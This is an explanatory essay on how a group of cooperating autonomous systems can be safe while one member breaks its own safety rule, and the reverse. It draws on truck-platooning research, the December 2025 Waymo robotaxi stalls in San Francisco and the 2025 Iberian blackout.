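# When a group of autonomous systems is safe but one of its members is not

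## What is an ecosystem of autonomous systems, and what does it mean for one member to be safe?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards goals with little or no human direction. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots, some power-grid controllers, and software agents that book travel or write code. Many of these systems work together, or soon will. Cars can drive in platoons, closely spaced lines that make better use of a motorway, and weeding robots can divide a field between them. Any set of autonomous systems that cooperate is a group, and each system in it is a member.

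Engineers have long experience of making a single machine safe. Making a group safe is harder because the conditions that keep one member safe differ from those that keep the whole group safe, and a group can meet one set of conditions but not the other. Systems engineers, safety engineers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem, using vocabularies that only partly overlap.

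### From groups to ecosystems

An ecosystem is a group whose members have different makers or owners and can join or leave while it runs. *Defining and Researching "Dynamic Systems of Systems"* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a swarm of field robots that a single manufacturer designs to cooperate only with their own kind. This swarm would become an ecosystem if a neighbour's robots, from another maker, could join it and start weeding.

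In the software business, an "ecosystem" is a product together with the firms and users that exchange services around it. In *On Autonomous Dynamic Software Ecosystems*, Capilla, Cioroaica and colleagues (2022) argued that existing designs for such ecosystems handle changing contexts and autonomous behaviour poorly. They used the term "autonomous dynamic ecosystem" for those that can handle both, and described four industrial examples. Barbora Buhnova, who co-wrote that paper, applied the idea to physical machines with David Halasz in *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems* (2022). They imagine four vehicles meeting at an intersection. Two run the same up-to-date safety software. The third runs a different maker's software, which handles only some of the known problems, and the fourth has a human driver who knows little or nothing about what the other three are running. Nobody designed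 the four vehicles to work together, and they are near each other for only a minute or so.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis distinguishes three ways an ecosystem's membership can change. Members appear, break down, recover or are expelled. They move, which changes their neighbours. They also take on new roles, as a car does when it becomes the leader of a platoon. A definition of safety for an ecosystem therefore has to cover these changes as well as the periods between them, and members that have not interacted before need some basis for trusting each other.

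### Who can order a member to accept risk

Ecosystems belong to a wider class that engineers call systems of systems. The standard account, Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), defines this class by two kinds of independence among the components, rather than by size, complexity or distance. Components have operational independence if each could still do something useful when separated from the whole. They have managerial independence if they actually run for their own purposes, under their own managers, while belonging to the whole. An air-defence network qualifies when its radars and missile batteries can and do operate separately, even if they are all on one ship. A single missile does not qualify, because its motor and sensor lack this independence.

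Maier then sorted systems of systems by how they are controlled. In a directed system, a central manager runs the whole for a set purpose, and the components normally follow, though they could work alone. Most air-defence networks are directed. In a collaborative system, the central body cannot compel anybody. The Internet is the main example. Its standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, cannot enforce the standards it publishes. Any enforcement comes from large network operators, which can refuse to carry an offender's traffic. A virtual system, such as a national economy, has no central authority and no agreed purpose.

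Later engineers recognise a further type, called acknowledged, which falls between directed and collaborative. According to *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, the systems engineers' shared online reference work, an acknowledged system of systems has a designated manager with objectives and resources for the whole, while the members keep their own owners, funding and goals and change only by agreement.

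These types matter for safety because they determine who, if anyone, may tell a member to accept a worse position for the sake of the others. Maier wrote that the designer of a directed system can require this of a component, at least to an extent, but that a component of a collaborative system is unlikely to be "induced to behave to its own detriment". Maier was writing about disadvantage in general, which includes danger. For example, a delivery company can program its own vans, but not a competitor's, to accept a minor collision so that another van misses a cyclist.

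Builders often overestimate how much control they have. Maier warned of this using the International Space Station, then in development, whose parts were as tightly coupled as those of a single machine but were managed separately, like a system of systems. The whole assembly depended on one Russian component to stay in orbit, and NASA, the integrating organisation, had limited influence over whether it would arrive on time or at all. For systems that nobody commands, Maier advised designing in incentives so that each participant judges that it gains more from taking part than from going its own way.

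That advice applies widely, since SEBoK reports a growing recognition that most systems of systems are collaborative or virtual. The same article explains that many members were in service for other purposes before anyone thought of combining them, and that the needs of the whole may conflict with the requirements their owners set. The engineers responsible for the whole then have to persuade the owners to take on new requirements, or add other systems to fill the gap.

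### Hazards, risk and bad states

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a worn brake or a drone hovering over a crowd. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety requirement is a condition that engineers place on a system to keep risk acceptably low, such as "stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead".

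The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this definition is too weak. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he interprets it as not dangerous enough to be recalled. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen also object that the industry's terminology emphasises risk from specifically identified hazards and assumes that a human is supervising the vehicle. Relying on identified hazards is especially problematic for a group, because a maker who lists one vehicle's hazards before anyone knows which other vehicles it will meet can hardly list the hazards that arise when they meet.

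Computer scientists define safety in terms of a system's states. A state includes the system's position, speed, battery charge and so on, together with the relevant facts about its surroundings. A safety property is a requirement that the system never reach a bad state, which Sifakis defines as one that could cause unacceptable harm to the system itself, to its environment or to people interacting with it. An invariant is a condition that holds at every moment. If B is the set of bad states, then "the system never enters B" is a safety property, and "the system is outside B" is the corresponding invariant. No length of trouble-free running can prove that a system has the property, though entering B once proves that it doesn't.

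Sifakis uses this to divide a machine's goals into two kinds. Invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, must hold all the time. Transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre or charging the battery to 80%, are reached once and then set aside. A machine needs both. A car whose only goal was to avoid collisions could meet it by staying in a locked garage, and a car whose only goal was to reach its destination might hit something on the way.

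Keeping an invariant takes more than checking that it holds now. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, with no room to swerve. It has hit nothing, so the invariant "no collision" still holds. But braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 900/16, or about 56 metres, to stop, so it can no longer avoid a collision. To be safe, it had to stay within the smaller set of states from which it could avoid the bad states through its own actions, whatever its surroundings did.

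Sifakis uses this point to criticize safety filters, which block an action if the very next state would be dangerous. A sequence of steps that each pass the filter can still end badly, because uncontrollable events happen between the machine's own moves, such as a pedestrian stepping out, rain starting, or another vehicle changing lanes. For any one member of a group, the other members' moves are uncontrollable in the same sense, so whether it can meet its own safety requirement depends partly on machines it does not command.

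"Never" is also an ideal. For systems in which failure can kill, Sifakis puts the dependability requirement at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous running. Sifakis adds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. In practice, saying that a machine satisfies an invariant means that engineers have good evidence it will break the condition extremely rarely.

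### What a member's requirement protects

A safety requirement on one member may protect the machine, the people in or near it, or its ability to do its job. A delivery drone's rule "never let the battery fall below 20%" could serve all three purposes: deep discharge wears out the cells, a drone that loses power could fall on somebody, and a drone with an empty battery cannot finish its round. Now suppose the group needs this drone to stay in the air until its battery is down to 12%. If the rule was meant to protect the cells, breaking it costs the owner a little money, but if it was meant to protect the people below, breaking it exposes them to a risk they did not choose.

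The ability to do the job is the easiest of these to overlook, and Sifakis treats it separately in his framework. It depends on what he calls operating conditions: enough charge, working brakes, and software free of critical failures. A system must meet them to pursue its goals, and some of them depend on other members. In one of his examples, a factory delivery robot with a faulty sensor takes several packages to the wrong places, after which the warehouse system and the other robots may stop relying on it. Nobody is hurt and the robot could still drive, but it can no longer do its work.

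Sifakis lists "safety and security conditions" among the operating conditions, by which he means faults and attacks that could compromise the machine's internal operation. His safety properties, by contrast, include harm to people. A report that a member has broken a safety requirement could therefore mean that a passenger is in danger or that a robot's backup computer has failed, and it helps to ask which before deciding how much the breach matters.

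### Member and group, in symbols

Sifakis also distinguishes individual intelligence from collective intelligence. A machine may be intelligent and reach its own goals safely without being able to cooperate towards the goals of a larger system. His example is a self-driving car that puts its own progress first. Such cars can avoid collisions and still contribute to jams in heavy traffic, or to deadlock, where each waits for another to move and none can. Collective intelligence needs some mechanism for reconciling the members' goals with those of the whole system.

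This is a position paper, and Sifakis argues from examples like that one without measuring how often such failures happen. But the point is logical and hardly depends on their frequency. Some conditions have no meaning for a single member. Adler and colleagues give the example of a traffic jam, which travels backwards, against the direction of the cars, and can outlast the accident or merging lane that started it. Neither is true of any car in the jam. An engineer who wants to rule out jams therefore has to write a condition about the cars as a group.

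The members of a group are numbered from 1 to n, and Si is the safety requirement of member i. The makers usually set these member requirements without knowing which group their machines will join. The group requirement, SG, is a safety condition on the joint state of all the members and the people around them. The group goal, G, is what the group is meant to achieve, which may have nothing to do with safety.

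For example, three robots in a warehouse might each have to stay at least one metre from every obstacle (requirements S1, S2 and S3). The group requirement SG is that no robot strikes a person and that the fire exit stays clear. The goal G is to load a lorry by noon. In Sifakis's terms, G is transient, while the other four conditions are invariants.

Each requirement permits a set of joint states. A state can satisfy S1 to Sn together and still violate SG, so engineers cannot ensure that the group is safe by checking its members one at a time. In the warehouse, for example, all three robots may halt in front of the fire exit at a correct distance from each other and from everything else, so that S1, S2 and S3 hold but SG fails. A safe group can also contain a member in breach, as when robot 1 squeezes to within half a metre of a shelf to let somebody out, which violates S1 but still satisfies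 SG.

So a group can be safe while one of its members violates its own safety requirement, and the group can fail even when every member meets its own. When the group's requirement conflicts with a member's, someone has to decide which takes priority, but often nobody in the group has the authority to order the others to follow that decision.

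## How can a group be safe while a member's safety requirement is broken?

As the warehouse example showed, the group requirement SG is not just S1 to Sn joined together. The members' requirements can hold or fail, and so can SG, which gives four possible combinations. Two lorries on a motorway can illustrate all four. Suppose each lorry must weigh no more than 40 tonnes and stay at least 80 metres behind any vehicle ahead. SG requires that neither lorry hits anything and that no bridge gives way beneath them.

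| Member requirements | Group requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All hold | Holds | The lorries drive 100 metres apart on an open road. |
| One fails | Holds | The lorries drive 10 metres apart. They have exchanged braking limits by radio, and the rear lorry can stop in time if the front one brakes. |
| All hold | Fails | The lorries drive 100 metres apart onto a long bridge that can carry 60 tonnes. Each lorry weighs 38. |
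| One fails | Fails | The lorries drive 10 metres apart with no radio link. The front one brakes hard and the rear one hits it. |

The bridge gives way because it bears the weight of both lorries, and neither lorry's weight limit accounts for the other lorry. The convoy with the working radio is harder to explain because its rear lorry has broken a rule meant to prevent crashes but is not going to crash.

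### Three reasons a breach can leave the group safe

One reason is that the member's rule can be stricter than the group needs. A lorry's maker sets its following distance without knowing what will be in front of it, so the distance has to be long enough for a vehicle that brakes very hard without warning. If the vehicle in front gives warning, much of that distance is unnecessary. A lorry that moves closer by that amount breaks its rule but puts its crew in no more danger.

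The rule may also protect equipment while SG protects people. For example, an automatic fire pump might normally shut down when its bearings overheat. If the building's control system overrides that shutdown during a fire, the sprinklers can keep running while everyone gets out. SG then holds, even though the overheating destroys the pump.

Finally, SG may count total harm, in which case gains to other members can outweigh one member's loss. Platooning research has a version of this. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) notes that researchers usually define a safe platoon as one with no collisions, but that a weaker definition considers how much damage collisions could do. By the weaker definition, a platoon in which two lorries bump at walking pace might still count as safe.

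A fall in the group's total risk can also hide a rise in one member's risk. *Assessing the safety benefits of CACC+ based coordination* (2024) compared two methods of coordinating emergency braking by the probability of a collision, the expected number of collisions and the speed of impact. Suppose a new method cut the expected number of collisions per emergency in a ten-lorry platoon by 40%, from 0.10 to 0.06, but raised the last lorry's share from 0.01 to 0.03. The risk to that lorry's crew would triple even though the platoon as a whole was safer.

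The pump's owner and the last lorry's crew have made a sacrifice, but breaking the overcautious rule did the other lorry no harm. An engineer can tell these cases apart by comparing the member's own chance of harm when it keeps the rule with its chance when it breaks it. If the chance is the same, the rule was stricter than it needed to be. If the chance goes up, somebody has to decide whether the increase is acceptable, and when people could be harmed, there are ethical limits on what anyone may decide for them.

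### The gap a vehicle needs when it knows nothing about its neighbour

The 80-metre rule in the table is a rounded version of one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a scheme that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It requires that a car never cause an accident, but not that it never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

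For a car following another in the same lane, the calculation starts from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate B, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car needs a reaction time ρ before it responds, and might be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u, the gap between them must be at least

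d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, and the next is its braking distance. The front car's own braking distance comes off the total, because the front car moves forward by that much before it stops.

Suppose both lorries are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. The rear lorry has a reaction time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and it can reliably brake at 4. The front lorry might brake at 8. In the worst case, the rear lorry covers 26 metres before braking, reaches 27 metres per second, and needs another 91 metres to stop. The front lorry stops in 39 metres. The required gap is 26 + 91 − 39, or about 78 metres.

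Much of that distance exists because the driver or computer in the rear vehicle cannot know how good the front vehicle's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of B as a trade-off, because a high value covers nearly every vehicle but makes for very defensive driving. If B were infinite, the rear vehicle would have to treat everything ahead as stationary, and the gap in this example would grow to 117 metres. They argue that regulators should choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

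They then proved that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formally verified the rule. So if every vehicle in the lane obeys it, there will be no rear-end collisions, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". For these collisions, S1 to Sn together guarantee SG. But SG does not guarantee S1 to Sn, because vehicles can avoid hitting each other without being 78 metres apart.

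### The same two lorries as a convoy

Now let the lorries exchange data. The front lorry's software limits its braking to 6 metres per second squared. The rear lorry reports that it can brake at 6 as well, since the 4 in the earlier calculation was a cautious minimum. When the front lorry brakes, it sends a radio signal, and the rear lorry starts braking 0.1 seconds later. The two braking distances are now equal and cancel out. All that remains is the distance the rear lorry covers in 0.1 seconds, which is 2.5 metres. (If it happened to be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during the delay, it would need 3.35 metres.)

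A gap of 10 metres is therefore 68 metres shorter than the rear lorry's own requirement, but it still leaves room to spare. However, with its braking limited to 6, the front lorry needs 52 metres to stop instead of 39, so its margin for stopping before an obstacle in the road is 13 metres smaller.

Suppose the radio then fails, and the rear lorry's reaction time goes back to 1 second. If the front lorry brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks from 10 metres to 7 before the rear lorry starts braking, and the rear lorry is by then travelling 6 metres per second faster than the front one. Both then brake equally hard, so the difference in speed stays the same, and just over a second later the rear lorry hits the front one at a relative speed of 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h.

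The lorries' braking ability also has to match. A hazard analysis of lorry platooning by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that engineers could reduce most hazards to the lowest risk level, but a difference in tyre grip between the leading and following vehicles was one of the few exceptions. If worn tyres limit the rear lorry's braking to 5 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 13 metres even with a perfect radio link. With a 10-metre gap, it hits the front lorry at about 4.5 metres per second.

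The breach is harmless only while the radio works and the braking figures are accurate. The 78-metre rule depended on neither. If the radio link is unreliable, the rule that seemed overcautious was protecting the rear lorry's crew, who are now taking on extra risk, probably to save fuel.

Defining safety by damage can also lead to a different design. If the gap had been only 1 metre when the radio failed, the rear lorry would have hit the front one at about 3.5 metres per second, because the difference in their speeds would have had less time to grow. An engineer trying to limit the damage from a first impact might therefore prefer a very short gap, even though a longer one would be better for preventing collisions.

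### How much platoons depend on their radios

Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated how lost messages affect a platoon of ten vehicles. The vehicles travelled at 30 metres per second, about 18 metres apart, and sent messages ten times a second. The leader then braked suddenly. As the share of lost messages rose past 70%, the smallest gap in the platoon fell sharply. At 82%, about a quarter of the runs ended in a collision or near-collision.

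A loss rate of 70% is very high, though deliberate jamming could cause it. The more worrying result came from 10,000 runs with a better-tuned controller and 80% of messages lost. In a typical run no gap fell below 8 metres, but a few runs ended in a crash. An engineer who ran the test only a few dozen times could easily have concluded that the platoon was safe.

These controllers had passed the usual test for platoons, string stability, which requires that a disturbance at the front not grow as it passes down the line. Chen and Cetinkaya point out that a string-stable platoon can still crash in a particular emergency. They also found that harder braking can help the leader but endanger the followers, because the leader stops sooner while the gaps behind it shrink.

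Results are more reassuring under less extreme conditions. *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025) tested a messaging scheme for vehicles 5 metres apart, with some followers making an emergency stop at 6 metres per second squared. With 120 vehicles on the road, the gaps stayed above 4 metres. With 480, they sometimes shrank to about 3 metres, but no vehicles crashed. According to *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), communication interruptions are more dangerous in a tightly coupled platoon, simulated with a fixed 15-metre gap, than in looser cooperative cruise control, where the gap grows with speed.

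When the link breaks, a vehicle can go back to its own sensors and its own rule. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) describes several systems that do this, but calls research on such fallbacks limited. It also notes that some platoon controllers allow for delayed messages but not for a complete loss of contact.

Returning to a longer gap is also dangerous. If the rear lorry slowed by 2 metres per second, it would need 34 seconds to open its gap from 10 metres to 78, and for much of that time it would be too close to stop safely. Braking hard instead would endanger whatever was behind it. *Incentive-based Platoon Formation* (2024) warns that an abrupt fallback can make a dense platoon less safe, and points to schemes that loosen the formation gradually.

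The members may not agree that anything is wrong. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) describes three vehicles, the second of which stops receiving messages from the third. The second keeps platooning, believing that it is now last in line, but the third may still be following closely and relying on it. The proposed algorithm makes all the vehicles drop to the same lower level of cooperation, one that is safe with the information they still have. It limits any disagreement to one round of messages.

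### Keeping the short gap without relying on a live link

The convoy used its radio to agree on braking limits beforehand and to warn of braking as it happened. Mair and Althoff designed a protocol that needs only the agreement. Each vehicle measures the distance and speed of the one ahead with its own sensors. Every tenth of a second, it checks whether it could make its next planned move, then brake fully, and still stop in time if the vehicle ahead immediately braked fully. If not, it looks for a safe action gentler than full braking, and brakes fully if there is none.

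The check can use the figures that a partner sent when the two vehicles linked up, but for a stranger's vehicle it has to use worst-case figures, which in the simulations included braking at 12 metres per second squared. In one simulation, the safe gap between two lorries with braking limits of 5 and 6 metres per second squared dropped as soon as they linked up.

Before a vehicle can brake harder than its agreed limit, the one behind it must confirm the change, and may need to drop back first. If the confirmation gets lost, the old limit stays in force. Mair and Althoff proved that this keeps the platoon from causing collisions even when communication fails, provided the sensors and the stated braking figures are accurate to within known errors. They tested the protocol only in simulation, including one run with three lorries and two cars in which the lorry with the weakest brakes left partway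 through.

Proofs of this kind show that each vehicle is safe behind the one in front, and infer from this that the whole line is safe. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) works out the conditions under which that inference is valid. So for rear-end collisions, engineers can often break SG down into smaller conditions after all. Each condition covers two neighbouring vehicles and what they have agreed, whereas a maker's original rule covered a single vehicle that had no agreement with those around it.

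### What platoon builders decided

ENSEMBLE, a European project that put lorries of up to seven brands into platoons, changed its plans after its first safety analyses. *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues, 2022) describes the two designs that resulted. In one, every lorry has a driver who remains responsible, and the gap between lorries is at least 1.4 seconds, or 35 metres at 90 km/h. In the other, only the leader has a driver, and the gap can shrink to 0.3 seconds, or 7.5 metres. The short gap would require the radio link, steering, brakes and engine control to meet the strictest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262. The project demonstrated the design with a driver in every lorry on public roads and left the other as a concept.

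For the version with drivers, Pezzano and colleagues examined 43 combinations of malfunction and driving situation. Only two were safety-critical. In both, the last lorry braked for no reason and a vehicle outside the platoon ran into the back of it. SG would not include this danger if it covered only the lorries.

Engineers also have to choose whether to test the platoon or each lorry. *Concept framework for the safety assessment of platooning trucks* (Op den Camp and van de Sluis, 2020) argues for testing each lorry, because each vehicle remains responsible for behaving safely within the platoon and because platoons vary too much in length, order and type of lorry to test them all. Seven different lorries, for example, can line up in 5,040 orders. The method tests each lorry as a leader, as a follower and as the last in line, and includes the messages it sends and receives in the test.

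They reasoned that each vehicle remains responsible for behaving safely within the platoon, and that platoons vary too much in length, order and type of lorry for anyone to test them all. For example, seven different lorries can line up in 5,040 orders. They therefore test each lorry as leader, follower and last in line, and include the messages it sends and receives in the test.

That is practical, but it depends on the messaging rules being right, because testing a single lorry will not show what happens when two lorries interpret the same message differently. Axelsson's systematic review, *Safety in Vehicle Platooning*, concluded that safety analysis methods still needed adapting to systems of systems, and that researchers had yet to deal with differences between vehicles or with companies that both cooperate and compete.

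### When each member's choice is allowed but the combination is not

The opposite failure, in which every member follows its rule but the group comes to harm, can affect power grids and fleets of robotaxis, but it can be shown with just two cars. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (Kim, Arcak and colleagues, 2018) describes two cars facing each other in the same lane, about to collide. Each can stay in its lane or switch to the other, and they avoid a crash only if exactly one switches.

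A central controller for both cars would have two safe options: the first car stays and the second switches, or the first switches and the second stays. Suppose instead that each car decides for itself and may take any action that appears in at least one safe option. Each car may then either stay or switch. If both stay or both switch, they crash, even though each car's action would have been safe if the other had done the opposite. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither car alone is at fault, and that the fault lies in their failure to negotiate.

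Let C(x) be the set of joint actions that the central controller allows when the group is in state x. Suppose each member independently picks any action that it takes in at least one joint action in C(x), and let IND(x) be the set of all joint actions that can result. IND(x) contains every joint action in C(x), but it may also contain others, and those can be unsafe. Splitting a safe controller among members that do not communicate can therefore make it unsafe.

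On a graph with one member's possible actions along the horizontal axis and the other's up the vertical axis, the safe combinations form a region. If each member has a rule that ignores what the other is doing, the combinations that the two rules allow form a rectangle. A rectangle drawn around the whole region usually includes some unsafe corners, which is the problem with the two cars. A rectangle drawn inside the region is safe without any communication, but it leaves out some safe combinations. A member that uses one of these has broken its rule without endangering anybody, as the rear lorry in the convoy did at 10 metres. Unless the safe region is itself a rectangle, no pair of separate rules can match SG exactly.

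Members do not have to negotiate all the time, however. Kim and colleagues developed a way to calculate how long they can act independently from a given state before they risk harm. In one example, two members steer a point that must stay inside a circle of radius 0.8. One controls its horizontal movement and the other its vertical movement, each at up to 1 unit per second. Starting from the centre, they could reach the edge in about 0.57 seconds. The method, which divides space and time into small steps, gave a more cautious result, guaranteeing safety for 0.29 seconds. The members can set a countdown for the guaranteed time and communicate only when it runs out.

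This requires every member to know the state of the whole group, and the examples involve only two members. The number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of members. Kim and colleagues also applied the method to two cars approaching a crossroads without signals. The longer the cars took to connect by radio, the larger the set of positions and speeds from which they could no longer be sure of avoiding a collision, so cars that connect slowly have to start negotiating further from the crossroads.

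## What happens when every member protects itself?

The two oncoming cars that Kim and colleagues described are hypothetical, but similar failures have happened on a much larger scale. In December 2025, driverless taxis held up traffic in San Francisco while they waited for permission to cross junctions. In April of that year, power plants across Spain disconnected from the grid to protect their equipment, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Neither is a perfect example of a group failing while every member follows its rule.

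### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Around midday on Saturday 20 December 2025, traffic lights began to go out in San Francisco. The power cut eventually affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, and officials blamed a substation fire (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so the car halts, waits its turn and crosses. If the software cannot determine whether it is safe to go, the car sends a request for confirmation to a remote assistant, who is a Waymo employee. The car stays where it is until the answer comes.

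Waiting for an answer is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light. The answer usually comes quickly, and a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days of the power cut, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that Saturday.

The trouble came when many cars sent requests at once. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. The cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

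Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stop a car could not end without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the others people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, so it does not show how many cars were stuck because of dark traffic lights.

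A calculation shows how a backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 assistants, who can each answer 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. On a normal day, each car sends one request for every four hours of driving, so the assistants receive about 200 an hour. Each request takes two minutes to answer, so only about seven cars are waiting at any moment.

Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send one request for every hour of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 800 requests an hour, 200 more than the assistants can answer. Waiting cars therefore accumulate until only 600 are moving, which is the number whose requests the assistants can handle. The other 200 are stopped, and each wait lasts 20 minutes on average. A fourfold rise in requests per hour of driving has increased the number of stopped cars about thirtyfold.

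Testing a single car would not reveal this problem, because how long a car waits depends on how many others need help. The real figures may be quite different. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

### What the emergency services saw

The city's account is more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

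Some incidents affected emergency crews. Firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car before other units could get in. Another Waymo car held up an ambulance, which reached its destination 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

Dispatchers who wanted a car moved also had to wait. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, probably because empty cars still had to get off crowded streets.

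Waymo and SFMTA disagree on some of the numbers. Waymo knew of two times emergency crews had moved its cars, while SFMTA found at least four. The agency thinks even its own figures are too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency and had little time to record incidents. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

If the group requirement SG includes letting ambulances through, the fleet failed to meet it that evening, even though many of the cars were doing what their designers intended. But a single company, Waymo, owned the cars, wrote their rules and ran the remote assistance, so it could have set the rules with the whole fleet in mind. In Maier's terms, the fleet is a directed system. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its present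 scale. Safety engineer Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune. The case is good evidence that a precaution designed for one car can cause trouble when hundreds of cars take it together, but it does not show that the trouble was unavoidable.

### The fix, and what regulators did

Waymo staff now receive an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out. This gives cars there information about the whole area that their own sensors can't provide, so they need to send fewer requests.

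City politicians were not satisfied. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), one of them, Bilal Mahmood, asked how the company could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that the staff's location had made no difference during the power cut, and that the company could bring in more assistants as demand rose. In the calculation above, doubling the number of assistants would clear the backlog, provided they were available before it formed.

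On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others blocked important streets and trapped shuttle buses. This time the cars were struggling with crowds and heavy traffic, which an update about power cuts would not have addressed. The head of the firefighters' union said the problem can also spread when Waymo cars travel in a line, because when the first one stops, all those behind it stop too.

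The San Francisco power cut has not led regulators to restrict Waymo. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked the company how it protected riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut as a reason to fear that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the staff ruled this out of scope because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for whether the cars drive safely, and broader policy belongs in a separate proceeding that is still open. The DMV did later bar Waymo from freeways, but that was because the cars had been driving through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways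 after construction zone incidents*.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows. The safety assessment would then account for fleet size, which makes sense if the danger comes from many cars needing help at once.

### Spain and Portugal lose power

The Iberian blackout involved much simpler machines. A protective relay opens a switch when the voltage it measures exceeds a set threshold. The relay is automatic but not autonomous in the full sense, because it does not plan or weigh one goal against another. The blackout is therefore evidence about how self-protection rules interact, but not about how sophisticated machines make decisions.

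The plants were protecting themselves against high voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines supply it when they are lightly loaded. Generators can absorb the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

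Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. For example, a plant set to a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it generates. If plants like this reduce their output by 500 megawatts, or disconnect while generating that much, they absorb about 100 megavars less and the voltage rises.

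ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises their final report of March 2026. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators stopped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines, but this lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 pm on 28 April 2025, the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts (kV) on a network designed for 400.

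| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Small wind and solar units producing another 208 megawatts cut back or disconnected. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 megawatts. |
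| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
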